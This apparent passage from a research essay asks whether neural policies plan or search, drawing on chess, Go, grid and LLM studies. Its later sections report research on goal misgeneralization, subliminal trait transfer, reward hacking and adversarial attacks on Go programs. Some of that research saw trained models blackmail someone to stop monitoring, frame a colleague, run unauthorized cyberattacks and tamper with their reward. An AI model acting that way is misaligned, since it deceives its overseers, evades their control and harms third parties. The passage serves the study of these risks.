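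In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) intervened on features much like Lindsey's in two models, with 1 and 2 billion weights. The interventions worked at the last token of the prompt but did nothing at the line break. This shows that the features can control the next word, but not that the model had chosen it earlier.

### One step at a time in written reasoning

To rhyme a line or choose between "a" and "an", a model needs a later word, which it can find by association. But the answer to a reasoning problem may depend on many steps, each needing the result of the one before. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested whether models already represent such answers while they are still writing out their reasoning. Across 12 kinds of task, they trained probes on Qwen3-32B and on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the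 same tasks with reinforcement learning.

The clearest case is parity, where the model has to determine whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The probe gave the right answer a probability of 51%, about the same as guessing, when the 7-billion-parameter model had one digit left to check, and 97% after the model had checked it. Computing the answer one step earlier would only have required combining the count so far with the last digit, which was already in the prompt. In another task, determining whether a path connects two points, the probe could detect the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or cycle.

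On questions about general knowledge, the probe could often predict something about the answer from the first few words of the reasoning, but its predictions were less accurate than the answers the same model gave when told to skip the reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe this early information as a gist based on pattern matching. It doesn't yet meet Hanna and Ameisen's standard for a plan, because nobody tested whether it shapes the reasoning that follows.

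The results are consistent with each other if these models mostly plan ahead when they can find the later word in about one step, such as getting a noun from its description. But the probes may have missed answers stored in another form. A model that is free to write down its steps also gains little by computing them early, so its short planning horizon is weak evidence about what it could solve without written reasoning.

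Training may also affect whether a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in ordinary training on text, a model that fails to plan for "an" is hardly penalized later, because the text supplies the right article anyway. A model trained on its own outputs has to continue from the words it chose earlier, which could favor planning. Xu's 7-billion-parameter model was trained this way and still showed no sign of looking one digit ahead, but it could write out its count. Today's leading models are far more capable than any in these studies. Planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 family, so larger models may well plan further ahead.

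### Does choosing a rhyme involve comparing candidates?

The best evidence that the model compares candidate words comes from the carrot couplet. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model used "habit" instead. The model therefore had at least two candidates, and how strongly each was active affected which one it used.

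Two heuristics could produce this result. Suppose the sound of "grab it" adds a point to every word that rhymes with it, and "carrot" adds a point to words associated with carrots. "Rabbit" gets two points and "habit" gets one, so "habit" wins when "rabbit" is suppressed. Llama's arithmetic rules select among possible sums in much the same way. Search, as defined here, would also require predicting what would follow from each choice, such as how well a line ending in that word would read.

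Other models may not even have candidate words. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two Gemma models toward either "night" or "light", which belong to the same rhyme family. This changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in the 9-billion-parameter model and 50 in the 27-billion-parameter one, less than steering between rhyme families could achieve. Such a model may plan little more than the final sound and choose the word later. Jacopin calls it "search" when rhyme words appear in a model's middle layers, but their presence alone shows at most that the model has candidates.

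The models' piecemeal abilities are weak evidence against a general search procedure, since a model with one should be able to use it for Spanish articles and couplets as well as for "a" and "an". They don't rule out a separate, narrow search for each task. Current evidence does not establish that models search for rhymes. A process like the program's would explain the results for planned nouns in Qwen-3, and a carefully worded certificate of no search could well be true in that case.

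If the model searches, then at the line break it should represent part of a possible line for each candidate word before it settles on one, perhaps the comparison "like a" for "rabbit" and the adjective "powerful" for "habit". An investigator could look for these fragments, then disrupt the one that leads to "rabbit" while holding the "rabbit" feature fixed in the earlier layers. If the model switched to "habit" before it wrote anything, it would be scoring words by the lines that lead to them. If it kept "rabbit" and wrote a clumsier line, the fragment would only be helping the model write toward a word it had already chosen.

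The test should also include couplets whose second line is hard to end with the more strongly associated word, for example because the prompt fixes the first half of that line. A model that searches should drop that word at the line break, while one that adds up associations should often keep it and then have difficulty completing the line. The openings would have to be unusual, because the model could have learned directly which endings fit a common one.

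## How much planning ability fits in a policy that does not search?

If a policy can plan well without searching, a certificate of no search is weak evidence of what a system can do. In the late 1980s, AI researchers argued about how well such a policy can plan, though the policies they discussed were tables and circuits.

### Universal plans

A classical planner works out a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal, and a robot then carries it out. The sequence may become useless if something unexpected happens, such as a baby knocking over the blocks that the robot is stacking. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed that, before the robot starts, a planner work out a universal plan, which gives an action for every possible state. At each step, the robot checks which state it is in and takes the action the plan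 gives for that state.

Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that universal plans would be too large. A robot with n on-off sensors can face 2^n situations. Even if the plan only has to say whether to act in each of them, there are 2^(2^n) different plans. The number of circuits with g logic gates is much smaller, at most

$$16^g\,(g+n)^{2g+1}$$

A circuit has n sensors and g gates. Each gate is one of 16 types and has two inputs. Each of these inputs, and the circuit's single output, comes from a gate or a sensor. g has to grow almost as fast as 2^n for there to be as many circuits as plans. A typical plan needs about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors, 20 million with 30 and 15 billion with 40.

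Ginsberg's example of a hard case was stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", since nine blocks allow more than 362,880 situations. In chess, moving a single piece one square can change the best move, so Ginsberg saw no reason to expect a compact plan. Ginsberg accepted that it is practical to plan for all reasonably likely situations. But an agent with such a plan can't easily use extra time to improve its choice, and it has no other way to choose when something unlikely happens.

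Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument is about arbitrary functions. The same argument would show that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that a small program can exploit, and a little memory helps too. To show this, Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of labeled blocks. With 45 blocks there are about 10^56 arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them with a circuit of 152 gates and a simulated visual system.

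Blockhead keeps five markers on the image of the blocks. One marks the block to copy next. The program puts another on a block with the same label, and moves a third up from there to check whether anything is on top. If so, it puts the top block on the table and checks again. Once the matching block is clear, the program adds it to the new stack and moves the first marker up by one. Blockhead never compares plans or predicts where a move will lead, so it doesn't search. It also ignores how the other blocks are placed, which is why it can handle so many arrangements.

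The visual system handles part of the task by finding blocks by label and reading their positions directly from the simulation. The 152 gates also run many times for each block, using the markers as memory, whereas a single-pass network would need enough layers to perform all those steps. Chapman conceded that this kind of design is good at getting around in the world but not at solving problems.

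### Rules for a 10 by 10 grid

The table for the 5 by 5 grid had about 5 billion entries. A 10 by 10 grid has 9,900 pairs of start and goal and 2^98 wall layouts for each pair, so its table would need about 3 × 10^33 entries.

If the walls never move, the agent needs only the 9,900 entries for that one layout, which take up less than 4 kilobytes. A table can therefore be a very good planner for many goals in one fixed building.

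The distance-spreading program still works if the walls can be anywhere. With 100 cells, 99 rounds and a generous 300 gates per update, it fits in a circuit of about 3 million gates that is right on every board. Chapman's point about structure holds here, but this program meets part of the definition of search. The two-rule program is smaller, but it gets stuck in pockets. So on the grid, a small policy that is always right contains something close to search, unless the environment is fixed.

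### How a network's size depends on the problem

*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this. A relational neural network represents objects and the relations between them, and it uses the same weights however many objects there are. Its depth is the number of layers, and its breadth is the largest number of objects that one stored fact can link. For example, "A is on B" links two objects.

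The analysis works backward from the goal. To clear block B when A is on top of it, a robot has to take A off. Before that, it has to clear A and then empty its hand without putting anything back on A. The width of a problem is the largest number of conditions the robot has to preserve while it achieves the next one. In this example, the width is 1. If the width is a fixed number k, a backward search takes time roughly proportional to N^(k+1), where N is the number of possible facts. A network of fixed breadth can carry out this search, but it needs about as many layers as the plan has steps.

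The network can be much smaller if a simple test of the current state shows which step to work on next. It then follows a single chain of subgoals without comparing alternatives, so it doesn't search in the sense used here. Stacking blocks allows such a test, because the robot only has to look at what is on top of B, but according to Mao and colleagues, Sokoban doesn't.

They sort six standard planning problems by what a network needs as the number of objects grows:

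| Depth | Breadth | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Carrying objects with a gripper |
| Grows | Fixed | Stacking blocks, delivering goods, running an elevator, driving a rover |
| Grows | Grows | Sokoban |

Mao and colleagues tested the role of depth by training networks on delivery problems with up to 10 cities. A three-layer network solved every problem of that size, but only 30% with 30 cities and 23% with 50. A network that ran more layers on larger maps solved them all. When the task was to clear a block, a shallow network also succeeded every time, since it could move blocks to the table until the right one was free. But with 50 blocks it took 15.7 moves on average, compared with 3.5 for the deeper network. So a lack of depth may only make solutions longer when mistakes are easy to undo, but may prevent the network from solving the problem when they are not.

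These results show which networks are large enough, but they don't prove that smaller ones must fail. Mao and colleagues therefore say only that a small policy for Sokoban may not exist. Their claim covers Sokoban levels of every size, so the network that solved 99% of levels on a 10 by 10 board doesn't contradict it.

### Why a single pass has limits

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions that lead to new states with fixed probabilities, and rewards. Planning in one means computing the policy with the highest expected reward. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that this problem is P-complete. This means that ordinary computers can solve it in reasonable time, but a very fast parallel method for it would yield one for every other problem solvable in reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe that no such method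 exists.

A forward pass is a parallel computation. Each layer performs a huge number of operations at once, but only a few layers run in sequence. If the conjecture is right, no shallow network of feasible size can solve every Markov decision process it receives as input.

Chance makes the problem hard to split up. Without it, a network can join short routes into longer ones, as the path-merging networks did, and seven doublings would cover any route on the 10 by 10 grid. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that problems without chance have very fast parallel solutions. When actions have uncertain results, the best choice in the first half of a plan depends on the value of each possible halfway state, and that value depends on the second half.

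The proof limits what a single pass can compute by any method, including search, so it doesn't show that a network that doesn't search is weaker than one of the same depth that does. Limits like this are why researchers measure opaque serial depth, the longest chain of steps a system can compute without producing readable text. A model that writes out its steps can get past the limit of a single pass.

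The proof also leaves a lot of room for strong play:

- It concerns networks that have to plan in any process they receive. A network that always works in the same environment can store much of the answer in its weights, as the table for a fixed building does.
- It describes what happens as problems grow without limit, while a chessboard always has 64 squares.
- It concerns the worst case. A network could fail on the hardest problems and still choose well in 99.9% of the situations it meets.

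Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, proved that, under another standard conjecture, no universal plan can be small, fast and able to solve every solvable problem all at once. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996) adds that a complete plan is possible without the limit on size, as in a full table, or without the limit on time, as in an ordinary search program. These results don't show how often the hard cases come up, so researchers have to measure that.

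### Copying a chess engine

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested Ginsberg's chess example directly 35 years later, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million games on the website Lichess. Stockfish made 15.3 billion estimates and spent 50 milliseconds on each, about 8,864 days in total. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict these estimates.

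A program chooses a move by running the network once for each legal move and playing the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. By the definition used here, the program searches one move ahead, although Ruoss and colleagues say that this involves no explicit search. A no-search certificate could therefore cover at most the network.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. The researchers call the higher rating grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* warns against that label because online ratings are well above those from in-person games and nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls.

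The network solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so memorized positions can't explain the result. Stockfish solved 99.8% with the same 50 milliseconds per move it had used to label the training data. In a tournament between programs, Stockfish was rated 2711 and the network 2299, a gap at which the network should win about 9% of the points. Larger networks came closer to Stockfish, but Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether scale alone would close the gap.

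The network also needed help to finish games. The training data counted every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however long it took, so in a winning position the network might start one checkmate, switch to another on the next move, and complete neither. In games against people and bots, the program therefore consulted Stockfish when the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%. This can't explain the network's strength in close positions, but it means that the Lichess ratings partly reflect Stockfish's search.

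### The exchange rate between training and search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much extra training it takes to replace search. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The networks learned by playing against themselves with a tree search, and after training Jones varied the size of the search they used during play.

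On the 9 by 9 board, ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much search compute at the same playing strength:

$$C_{\text{search}} \propto C_{\text{train}}^{-1.18}$$

At this rate, a developer who wants to cut the search to 1/64 of its size needs about 34 times the training compute. The trade-off continued until the search covered only a single position. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. But training happens only once, so replacing search can be worthwhile for a system that will make many decisions.

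The training compute needed for perfect play rises steeply as the game gets harder. It went up sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column, even with a search of 64 positions during play. Going from 9 by 9 to 13 by 13 would multiply it by about 2,400 if the trend continued. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) later found that strength rises with training compute in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, but that is not evidence that training compute substitutes for search at the same rate in those games.

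### Searchless play in 2025 and 2026

*Chessformer* (2026) reports that a network with 191 million weights, using one pass per move, was rated above the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues while using less than a fiftieth of the computation. The network learned from games in which Leela searched 600 positions per move. It played even better when a program tried each legal move and compared the network's estimates for the resulting positions. The ratings below come from two tournaments that use the same reference point, but small differences between them mean little.

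| Player | Search outside the network | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, largest network | One move ahead | 2299 | 95.4% |
| *Chessformer*, one pass | None | 2374 | 93.5% |
| *Chessformer*, every legal move | One move ahead | 2466 | 97.2% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | Full search | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Older Leela network | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

Longer plans are still much harder for a single pass. *Beyond Search-Imitation* tested the *Chessformer* network on forced checkmates from Lichess and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move preserved a forced mate within the remaining number of moves. The network solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five.

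Part of this decline comes from having more moves to get right, but the first move also seems to get harder. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the resulting positions are as hard as other mates in four, the network finds the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time, compared with 83% for a mate in four and 94% for a mate in three. In p.b.'s test, an older Leela network did better on longer checkmates, but those were composed problems, and p.b. counted only the first move.

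More training for play without search has so far added little. The network played against itself with one pass per move and was rewarded for the results. The best version gained about 17 rating points, and the training recovered a winning move only if the network had already given it a probability of about 5% or more. Training on puzzles alone raised the network's score on the hardest ones from 60% to 68% but lowered its rating by 258 points. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor measure of how well a policy plans over a whole game.

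Search still helps, but better training can partly replace it. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that a small network called ChessLFM gained about 310 points from its own three-move search but took about 30 times as long per move. Two of the *CHSM8* networks, using a single pass, still slightly beat ChessLFM with search. The scale rates programs by their games against Stockfish. The networks trained by Ruoss and colleagues score between 2403 and 2584 on it, so ratings from different studies are hard to compare.

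### Positions unlike the training data

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-weight network to predict Stockfish's best move directly. They removed every training position that a player can reach only by promoting a pawn, such as one with three white queens. The network solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions, close to its 58.8% on ordinary puzzles, so it had clearly done more than memorize its training positions.

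Mészáros and colleagues' network did worse when it had to play whole games under new conditions. It came third in an ordinary chess tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, but fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. Its rating went from 115 points above one of the Stockfish versions to 124 points below it. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network also did worse in Chess960, falling from 2054 points to 1539. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, Mészáros and colleagues' network came last, although about 96% of its moves were legal.

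Against opponents on Lichess, however, the network's rating was about the same in Chess960 as in ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and memorized openings, so shuffling the pieces makes them weaker too. A policy can therefore play unfamiliar positions poorly compared with a search program and still compete with people.

The most extreme boards had up to 15 white knights and four rooks against a lone king. On these boards, 90% of the network's moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice and 13.8% were among its top ten. With perhaps 80 legal moves available, choosing among them at random would score about the same. Matching Stockfish is a harsh test here because many moves may win, but the network clearly retained the rules better than the strategy.

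### What the absence of search implies about ability

In this research, "searchless" means that no program runs a tree search around the network. Nobody has certified that the networks don't search internally, and the look-ahead found in Leela suggests that they do more than match patterns. The chess results therefore show how much planning ability fits in one forward pass. A network that relied only on heuristics might be weaker.

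A system with a no-search certificate could still plan well. Blockhead and the table for a fixed building both plan perfectly without search, and a developer can improve a system's planning through training. The certificate would only give reason to expect the system's performance to drop faster than a search program's as plans get longer and situations less familiar. Three measurements would test this.

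An investigator could measure the network's strength as an amount of search by playing it against a plain search program that judges positions only by counting pieces, and finding how many positions per move the program has to examine to match the network. They would then repeat the test in Chess960, in games with extra queens, and under invented rules. If the number stays high, the network has learned a method that also works outside ordinary chess. If it falls close to one, most of the network's ability was stored knowledge about ordinary chess.

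Researchers could also separate the effect of a plan's length from that of its unfamiliarity by withholding training data, as in the proposed test with bishop blocks. They would train the network without any positions in which a player can force checkmate in more than three moves, then test it on mates in four to eight. A general look-ahead rule should keep working beyond three moves until the network runs out of layers. Comparing unfamiliar mates in two with familiar ones would show how much unfamiliarity matters by itself.

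Finally, the investigator could count how many games a network needs in a new variant to regain its old standing against the same engines. If it needs millions, its weakness in new situations limits what it can do after deployment. If it needs a few hundred, any system that keeps learning would soon overcome that weakness.

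## Do amortized policies inherit the dangers of the optimizers they imitate?

A network that has learned to play almost as well as a search program may also have learned whatever makes the program dangerous. An optimizer can be dangerous in at least four ways. It may competently pursue a wrong objective, exploit a flaw in the score it optimizes, find a new plan that no one is prepared for, or work out another plan if someone blocks its first. An amortized policy could inherit some of these dangers without the others.

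Some of the policies that researchers have tested learned by copying a search program's moves or another network's outputs. Others learned from rewards, so the optimizer whose dangers they might inherit is the training procedure.

### Pursuit of a wrong objective

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained feedforward networks to play CoinRun, a simple video game, from screen pixels. The player starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for getting past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places for the test, the agent still coped with the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but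 uses them for the wrong goal.

The same thing happened in mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner kept going there after the researchers moved the cheese. Another agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, much like the agent in Hubinger and colleagues' hypothetical example of the red doors.

Langosco and colleagues judge from behavior alone whether an agent is pursuing a goal. They compare the explanation that it is trying to maximize some reward with the explanation that it is following a fixed program with no goal. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while a path that got stuck because the start had moved had a 6.7% probability. The test does not check for search, and the researchers write that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

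One of their experiments is evidence against a simple kind of search. The training method produces an actor, which picks the next move, and a critic, which estimates how much reward remains. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood next to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. An agent that chose its moves by comparing these estimates would have stayed there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases.

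So a policy can pursue a wrong objective without any known search, and it does so very competently in levels that look familiar. Search should still help an agent get further in unfamiliar levels, as in the red-door example. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a mistaken idea of what is rewarding, a better model of its environment can make it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

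More varied training reduces the problem. The CoinRun agent did much better when 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. The training objective also matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes the average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst-case shortfall from the best possible policy. In grid worlds, training methods based on this shortfall were more robust, although they did not always find the policy the theory describes.

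To measure how much of the danger carries over, an experimenter could write a search program that always heads for the upper right corner and train a network on its moves in mazes with the cheese in that corner. The experimenter would then move the cheese and gradually make the mazes less familiar. If, in familiar mazes, the network reaches the empty corner as often as the program does, it has inherited the program's objective. How often it gets stuck as the mazes become less familiar would show how much of the program's competence it lacks.

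### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An imitator might also pick up its teacher's objective from data unrelated to that objective. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), they gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal, had the model generate data, and removed every explicit reference to the animal. A student model trained on that data still acquired the preference.

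Their explanation depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its preference. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights affect the outputs on the training data. The teacher's outputs then differ from the untrained student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

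$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The product cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the data is about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) adds that even when the student moves toward Δ, the preference appears only if the weights changed by training on the unrelated data also affect the answers where the preference would show.

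A shared base model therefore matters because it makes transfer predictable, but later studies found transfer without one. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer between models with different starting weights, training texts, sizes and architectures. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), preferences for animals and plants passed only weakly from a Qwen model to a Gemma model, though the effect grew with the amount of data. But when the researchers told the Qwen teacher that it was GPT, a Gemma student trained on 100,000 of its outputs ranked GPT first among possible identities, although those outputs never mentioned GPT.

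Filtering is not a reliable defense either. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) describes an experiment on number sequences that removed an easily visible statistical difference between two teachers. The difference between the students' preferences was still 104% of its original size.

The transfer is usually partial and not very precise. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained on number sequences shifted toward the teacher's trait on unrelated images, but only 13 to 46% as much as the teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also pick up related traits, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own trait.

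Favorite animals and model names are much simpler than an objective that a system pursues over many steps, so these results show only a possible route for inheriting such an objective. A direct test would use a teacher that goes to one corner of a maze even when the cheese is elsewhere. The teacher would generate data for an unrelated task, and the experimenter would train students on that data, some with the teacher's starting weights and some with different ones. The experimenter would then train all the students briefly on mazes where the cheese is in that corner, move the cheese, and see which students still go to the corner.

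The worry is smaller for a network that copies a hand-written search program, such as breadth-first search. The program has no trained weights, so the network can learn only what the program's moves contain.

### Exploitation of a flawed score

The agent in CoinRun learned the wrong lesson from a correct reward, but often the reward itself is wrong. Language model developers commonly use a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and an optimizer can find answers that this network overrates.

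Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared direct and amortized optimization against the same kind of reward model. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people to supply the true score. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its judgments. They then raised the proxy score directly, by best-of-n sampling (picking the highest-scoring of n answers), and by amortized optimization, using reinforcement learning.

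Under both methods, the true score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The two curves had different shapes:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gain in the true score. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The researchers fitted the constants α and β separately for each method.

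According to these formulas, best-of-n sampling loses all its gains once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning loses them at about 7.4 times. Reinforcement learning has the larger margin, but it also moves much further from the initial policy, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 samples, and reaching four times that would take about 50 billion samples. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in the true score.

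Both methods over-optimize because the proxy score is the true score plus an error, and selecting for a high sum also selects for a high error. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, on average only half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the true score. That alone would slow the rise in the true score but not reverse it. The fall requires another cause, such as errors that get worse as answers become more unusual. This applies whether the selection takes place in training or at run time. Removing the separate reward model doesn't help much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences.

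An amortized policy therefore inherits the exploits that its training found. In one respect the policy is worse than the optimizer itself, because correcting the reward model immediately improves the answers from best-of-n sampling, while the trained policy keeps the old exploit until someone retrains it.

It is less clear whether the policy can also find new exploits. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to imitate over a thousand harmless examples of reward hacking on short tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored. The models then hacked in new ways, and some also misbehaved in areas unrelated to scores. This is the most relevant result for amortized policies, because the models learned purely by imitation.

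Training on rewards can have similar effects. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could usually pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. The instructions included hints on how to cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to misbehave elsewhere, for instance by blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system or framing a colleague for a violation. Runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

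When the instructions stated that cheating counted as aligned behavior, the model still learned to cheat but misbehaved about as little elsewhere as models that had never cheated. Models trained with and without this statement earned the same kind of reward in the same way, so the wider misbehavior seems to come from what the model associates with cheating. That looks more like generalization from learned responses than like an internal search for reward. However, the effect of such instructions is not settled. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) partly replicated the spread of misbehavior but, according to Jose and Stastny, measured no benefit from the instructions.

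Training on reward hacking also does not always cause such broad misbehavior. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment after training on examples of reward hacking, although an internal feature linked to a toxic persona became more active. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) describes a large model that Anthropic trained on 80 tasks with known loopholes. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks and tampered with its own reward, but it behaved well when there was no clear grader. Many language models can reason in text before they act, so results like these do not show what a policy without search would do.

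A cleaner test would train a policy against one flawed reward model, then replace that model with one that has a different flaw and tell the policy about the change without training it further. Best-of-n sampling should start exploiting the new flaw at once. If the policy does so too, it has inherited some of the ability to find exploits, but if it only repeats its old ones, it has inherited just the exploits already found.

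### Plans that no one has seen

When a network learns from a search program's moves, the training data includes the move the program chose in each situation but not the lines it rejected. If an amortized policy stays close to its data, as Millidge argues, the network should copy the results of search without gaining the ability to compute new ones.

The argument concerns plans that are new to the policy. A plan can be new to people but not to the policy, because the search may have found it during training. Overseers might then first see it when the policy uses it.

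Attacks on Go programs test the argument. KataGo is built and trained much like Leela, so its network alone is an amortized copy of the network plus tree search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the strongest version of KataGo at the time played like a weak professional without search, and that it played better than any human when it used more than 128 visits per move. A visit is one step of the search, and a single visit amounts to using the network alone.

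Researchers trained attackers solely to beat KataGo. One attacker gets the network to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and KataGo's scoring rules give a player no points for territory that still contains opposing stones. Playing without search, the network passed and lost in 247 of 250 games. After its last move, it always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. Another attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Both attackers lose to human amateurs, so they don't beat KataGo by being good at Go.

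KataGo's developer later added ring positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) went further. They alternated attack and defense for nine rounds, then trained a fresh attacker against the final network. The percentages below are the attackers' win rates.

| Attack | Less search by KataGo | More search by KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Passing trick, 2022 network | 99.9% with no search | Fails from 32 visits |
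| Ring trick, 2022 network | 100% with no search | 97.3% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| New ring trick, network after nine rounds of defense | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |

The passing trick supports the argument. It leads to positions unlike those in KataGo's own games, and in those positions the network's learned response is badly wrong but a small search corrects it. The trick also shows that an amortized policy can fail in ways its teacher did not. Similarly, the chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's estimates could switch between forced checkmates without completing any.

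The ring trick shows the limits of the argument, because search can compute a new answer only if its evaluation can identify a good one. KataGo's search evaluates positions with the same network, so it shares the network's blind spot. KataGo often did not detect that it was losing until one move before the capture. At 10 million visits, it took more than an hour per move and still lost most games.

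The weakness appears in more than one type of network. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, and an attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. In a card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) found that agents that were about equally strong against each other could differ by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them. The study attributes the greater robustness to search, but it trained only one such opponent per agent.

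The attackers themselves show that a learned policy can contain a plan no one has seen before. People had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited either weakness. The attackers discovered how to exploit them during training. They normally search too, but the new attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained still won 13% of its games with its own search switched off.

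A policy can therefore inherit plans that are new to people if the optimizer found them during training, though it may execute them less well. It inherits much less of the optimizer's ability to find further plans. To measure how much, an experimenter could train a network to imitate a searching attacker, then, with no further training, have both play a Go program with a different, deliberately planted weakness and compare their success.

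### Adaptation when blocked

A search program whose route is blocked can search again from its current position. A policy can also react to an obstacle it sees, as the two-rule grid program does when it follows a wall, but this works only if its learned responses lead around the obstacle. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes, for instance, almost never reached their goals after detours.

The Go attackers had the same difficulty, even with 600 search visits per move. Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code to prevent it from passing when that could still affect the result. The attacker that relied on the passing trick then lost all 1,000 games. Its search did not find another way to win, presumably because the network guiding it had learned only one.

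A new attacker learned the ring trick after 2,223 GPU-days of training, compared with about 20 for the passing trick. KataGo's developer then started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions, and the attacker won none of its 50 games against a later network with 32 visits. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

KataGo is no better at adapting, because its weights stay fixed between games. It can therefore lose to the same trick repeatedly. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the ring trick from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

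Of the four dangers, adaptation seems to carry over least to a policy with fixed weights, except when the policy meets obstacles similar to those in its training data. A system that keeps learning can regain the ability to adapt, at a speed that depends on how fast it trains.

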